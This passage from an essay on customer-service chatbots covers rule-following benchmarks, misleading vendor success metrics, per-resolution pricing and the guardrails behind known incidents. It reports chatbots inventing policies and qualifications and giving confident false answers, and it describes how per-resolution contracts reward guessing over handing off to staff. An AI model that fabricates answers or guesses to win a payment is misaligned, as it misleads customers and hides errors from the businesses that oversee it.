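The shoe shop accepts returns of "unworn" shoes. Its written policy leaves the clerk to look at the soles and decide whether a walk around the living room counts as wear, so a program has no complete rule to check an answer against. Even when a policy states its exceptions, software may mistranslate them, as Amazon's automated reasoning did with Ryanair's refund rules.

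Language models also have trouble applying complicated rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline's policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Removing the shop's policy lowered the success rate there only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because the shop's rules were close to common sense and the model could often guess them, unlike the airline's.

Chatbots find a bank's rules even harder to follow. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes a simulated bank with 698 internal documents. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. The figure rose to only 40% when Sierra gave models the exact documents they needed, so finding the right document was only part of the problem. Qwen3.8 Max has since raised the best score to 51.3% in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

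Models can also answer the usual version of a question instead of the one asked. In Humanity's First Exam, this error and accepting a false assumption together accounted for 8% of wrong answers. One example was giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. Similarly, a customer service chatbot could give the usual returns rule for a shop that has an unusual one.

However, complicated rules don't always require judgement. The airline's baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership level and cabin, so a programmer could put it in a small table. τ-bench had software enforce some rules, such as rejecting a payment method that wasn't in the customer's account, but left the baggage rule to the model. Yao and colleagues also designed every task to have only one correct result, so the agents failed at rules that required no discretion.

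Many failures have little to do with policy. In a sample of GPT-4o's failures at the shop, a quarter came from misunderstanding or ignoring the rules, while more than half came from wrong details or information. In *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, Ray attributes 94.8% of voice agents' failures to problems with basic conversational skills that any business would need. The difficulty of formalising a policy helps explain slow progress on disputed refunds, but it hardly explains why a voice agent can't take down a customer's name.

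### Success rates that leave out false answers

Suppliers often advertise containment, the share of conversations that end without a handover to a person. Others advertise resolution, which should mean the customer's problem was solved, but a supplier may count a problem as solved when the customer doesn't come back. "Accuracy" may cover all conversations, only the questions the chatbot answered, or only the words it transcribed.

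Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot has 1,000 conversations. It hands 200 to staff, answers 600 correctly and gives false answers in 80. The other 120 customers leave without an answer. Within a week, 10 of the customers who got false answers and 60 of those who got no answer contact the shop again.

| What the supplier reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 800 of 1,000 ended without staff | 80% |
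| Resolution, if silence counts as success | 730 of 1,000 didn't need staff or come back | 73% |
| Resolution, checked by people | 600 of 1,000 got the right answer | 60% |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 600 of 680 | 88% |
| False answers | 80 of 1,000 | 8% |

All five figures describe the same chatbot. A supplier can truthfully advertise 88% or 80% without mentioning the 8%. The 73% includes 70 customers who got a false answer and apparently believed it.

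Real suppliers' figures vary just as much. Presto's 95% and the 98% from Checkers and Rally's both measured how rarely restaurant staff intervened, and Klarna's published figures don't include a rate of false answers. There are exceptions. LinkedIn researchers, for example, measured unsupported claims in their own support system, but a buyer can't count on finding such a figure.

Independent tests of the same model can also give very different results. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live completed 94.6% of tasks in Artificial Analysis' live conversations with people and 30.1% on τ-Voice 2.0. The live conversations include booking a dental appointment and ordering takeout, which is much like ordering at a drive-through, and they count as successful if the model takes the correct final action. τ-Voice 2.0 uses customer service problems, so a restaurant and a bank could reasonably draw opposite conclusions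 about the model.

A ranking can also combine scores from different tests. LLM Reference ranks Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, second because it scored 94.7% on phone company tasks. The model scored 69.9% on shop tasks and 38.1% on banking.

Most general tests of agents helped little with reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that five well-known benchmarks, including AgentBench and SWE-bench, report success on a single run under ideal conditions. Even τ-bench wasn't designed to count false statements, and an agent can pass it after breaking a rule, for example by processing a return without the customer's confirmation.

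Poor measurement helps explain why buyers didn't know how much protection they needed, but not why they didn't find out for themselves. Any company with a chatbot has its conversations on file and can pay people to check a few hundred of them.

### Paying for coverage

Companies may not have looked for errors because finding them would have made automation seem less profitable. Most service leaders told Gartner that executives were pressing them to introduce AI, and every question a chatbot declines reduces the savings from automation.

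Suppliers' contracts can add to the pressure. Sierra charges roughly $0.99 to $1.50 for each successful resolution, according to Sacra's *Sierra Becomes Primary Voice Channel*. This is better for the buyer than paying for every conversation, because the supplier earns nothing when the chatbot plainly fails. How much this pricing rewards guessing depends on what counts as a successful resolution.

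Suppose a supplier earns $1 whenever a customer doesn't come back, but nothing when the chatbot hands the customer to a person. If customers believe whatever the chatbot says, a false answer earns as much as a right one. The supplier then makes more money if the chatbot always answers, just as a model scores higher on an ordinary benchmark if it always guesses.

The buyer could deduct $9 for each false answer instead of paying for it. Like a nine-point penalty on a benchmark, this makes guessing unprofitable below 90% confidence. But it works only if the buyer finds every false answer. If reviewers check one conversation in ten, the deduction has to be $99 to have the same effect, because the supplier still earns $1 for each false answer they miss. A supplier that charges $1 per conversation is unlikely to agree to a $99 deduction.

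There is little direct evidence that such contracts have delayed guardrails. Some buyers do care about quality. McDonald's ended its test with IBM, and far fewer companies now plan to automate customer service almost completely. Sierra published tests that leading models mostly failed, although it sells finished agents and so benefits from showing that a model alone isn't enough.

Incentives better explain what companies did after they learned of an error. In New York, for example, only the new mayor stood to gain from shutting down the chatbot.

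### Customers who do the unexpected

A company can test a chatbot only against customer behaviour that someone has thought of. Simulated customers follow a brief, while real ones joke, lose patience, change their minds and see what they can get away with.

A small trial can miss customer behavior that is almost certain to appear at scale. If one customer in 10,000 tries something the testers didn't imagine, a trial with 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a customer. Across two million orders, the number Taco Bell's system had handled by 2025, there would be about 200 such customers, and some would post videos of what happened.

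Researchers learn from the same videos and posts. Kelly and colleagues built their test categories from simple failures that people had shared on social media after new models came out, so the public had found these weaknesses before there was a benchmark for them.

This explains why a company might not foresee a particular request, but a safeguard such as a quantity cap can limit the damage from unforeseen requests.

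### Safeguards that companies could have used

By 2022, programmers had been setting quantity limits, minimum prices and approved wording in ordinary software for decades, and none of these required a better language model. One view is that companies launched without basic precautions and later blamed the novelty of AI.

One theoretical objection to guardrails is that no set of checks can be perfect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that every language model must be wrong about something and that a second model can't catch every error. The proof constructs a set of correct answers that differs from each model's answers in at least one place. It doesn't show how often a chatbot will be wrong about refunds, and it doesn't apply to approved text or caps on order quantities.

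A more serious objection is that such criticism relies on hindsight. After any failure, critics can name a rule that would have prevented it, but a company has to choose its rules in advance, and each one may make the chatbot refuse reasonable requests. It is fairer to judge the company by whether it could have predicted the subject of the error and whether a safeguard would have greatly reduced the range of requests the chatbot could handle.

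| Failure | Safeguard available at the time | Does the criticism fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's invented specialist titles | Approved text about the doctors' qualifications | Yes |
| Air Canada's bereavement fares | The wording from its own policy page | Yes |
| Hundreds of dollars of chicken nuggets at McDonald's | A cap on quantity or price | Yes |
| New York's illegal business advice | Closing or restricting the chatbot once the errors were known | Yes, for the response |
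| The one-dollar Chevrolet | No power to complete a sale | No, the limit worked |
| Taco Bell's 18,000 cups of water | A cap, with handover to staff | Only if the system crashed |
| Cursor's invented login policy | Staff review of every reply | Partly |
| Misheard changes to drive-through orders | Reading the order back | Partly |

The clinic is the clearest case. The court found that patients were certain to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and a short approved answer to that question would have left the chatbot free to discuss everything else. Air Canada could also have predicted questions about bereavement fares, since it had a page about them. If its chatbot was an older scripted one, comparing the script with the page would have been an even simpler safeguard.

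New York's case is more complicated because the chatbot's purpose was to explain the city's rules, and limiting it to approved text would have removed much of its value. The city could plausibly have argued before launch that it didn't know how often the answers would be wrong, but not after the journalists published their tests.

Cursor's chatbot was harder to protect because the company was still investigating the logouts. Approved wording works only for questions that staff have anticipated, and the available checkers would have blocked some good replies. If staff had read every reply, they would probably have caught the invented policy, but the company would have lost much of the saving from using a chatbot. Labelling the replies as AI-generated, which Cursor did afterwards, would have cost almost nothing and given customers a reason to doubt the answer.

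The criticism applies least to drive-through mistakes. If a driver asks for no onions and the speech recogniser misses the word "no", a menu check can't catch the error. The driver may notice when the system reads the order back, but the mystery shoppers still encountered customisation errors on their 2025 visits. Fixing those errors required better speech recognition and interpretation, which a rule added to the till couldn't provide.
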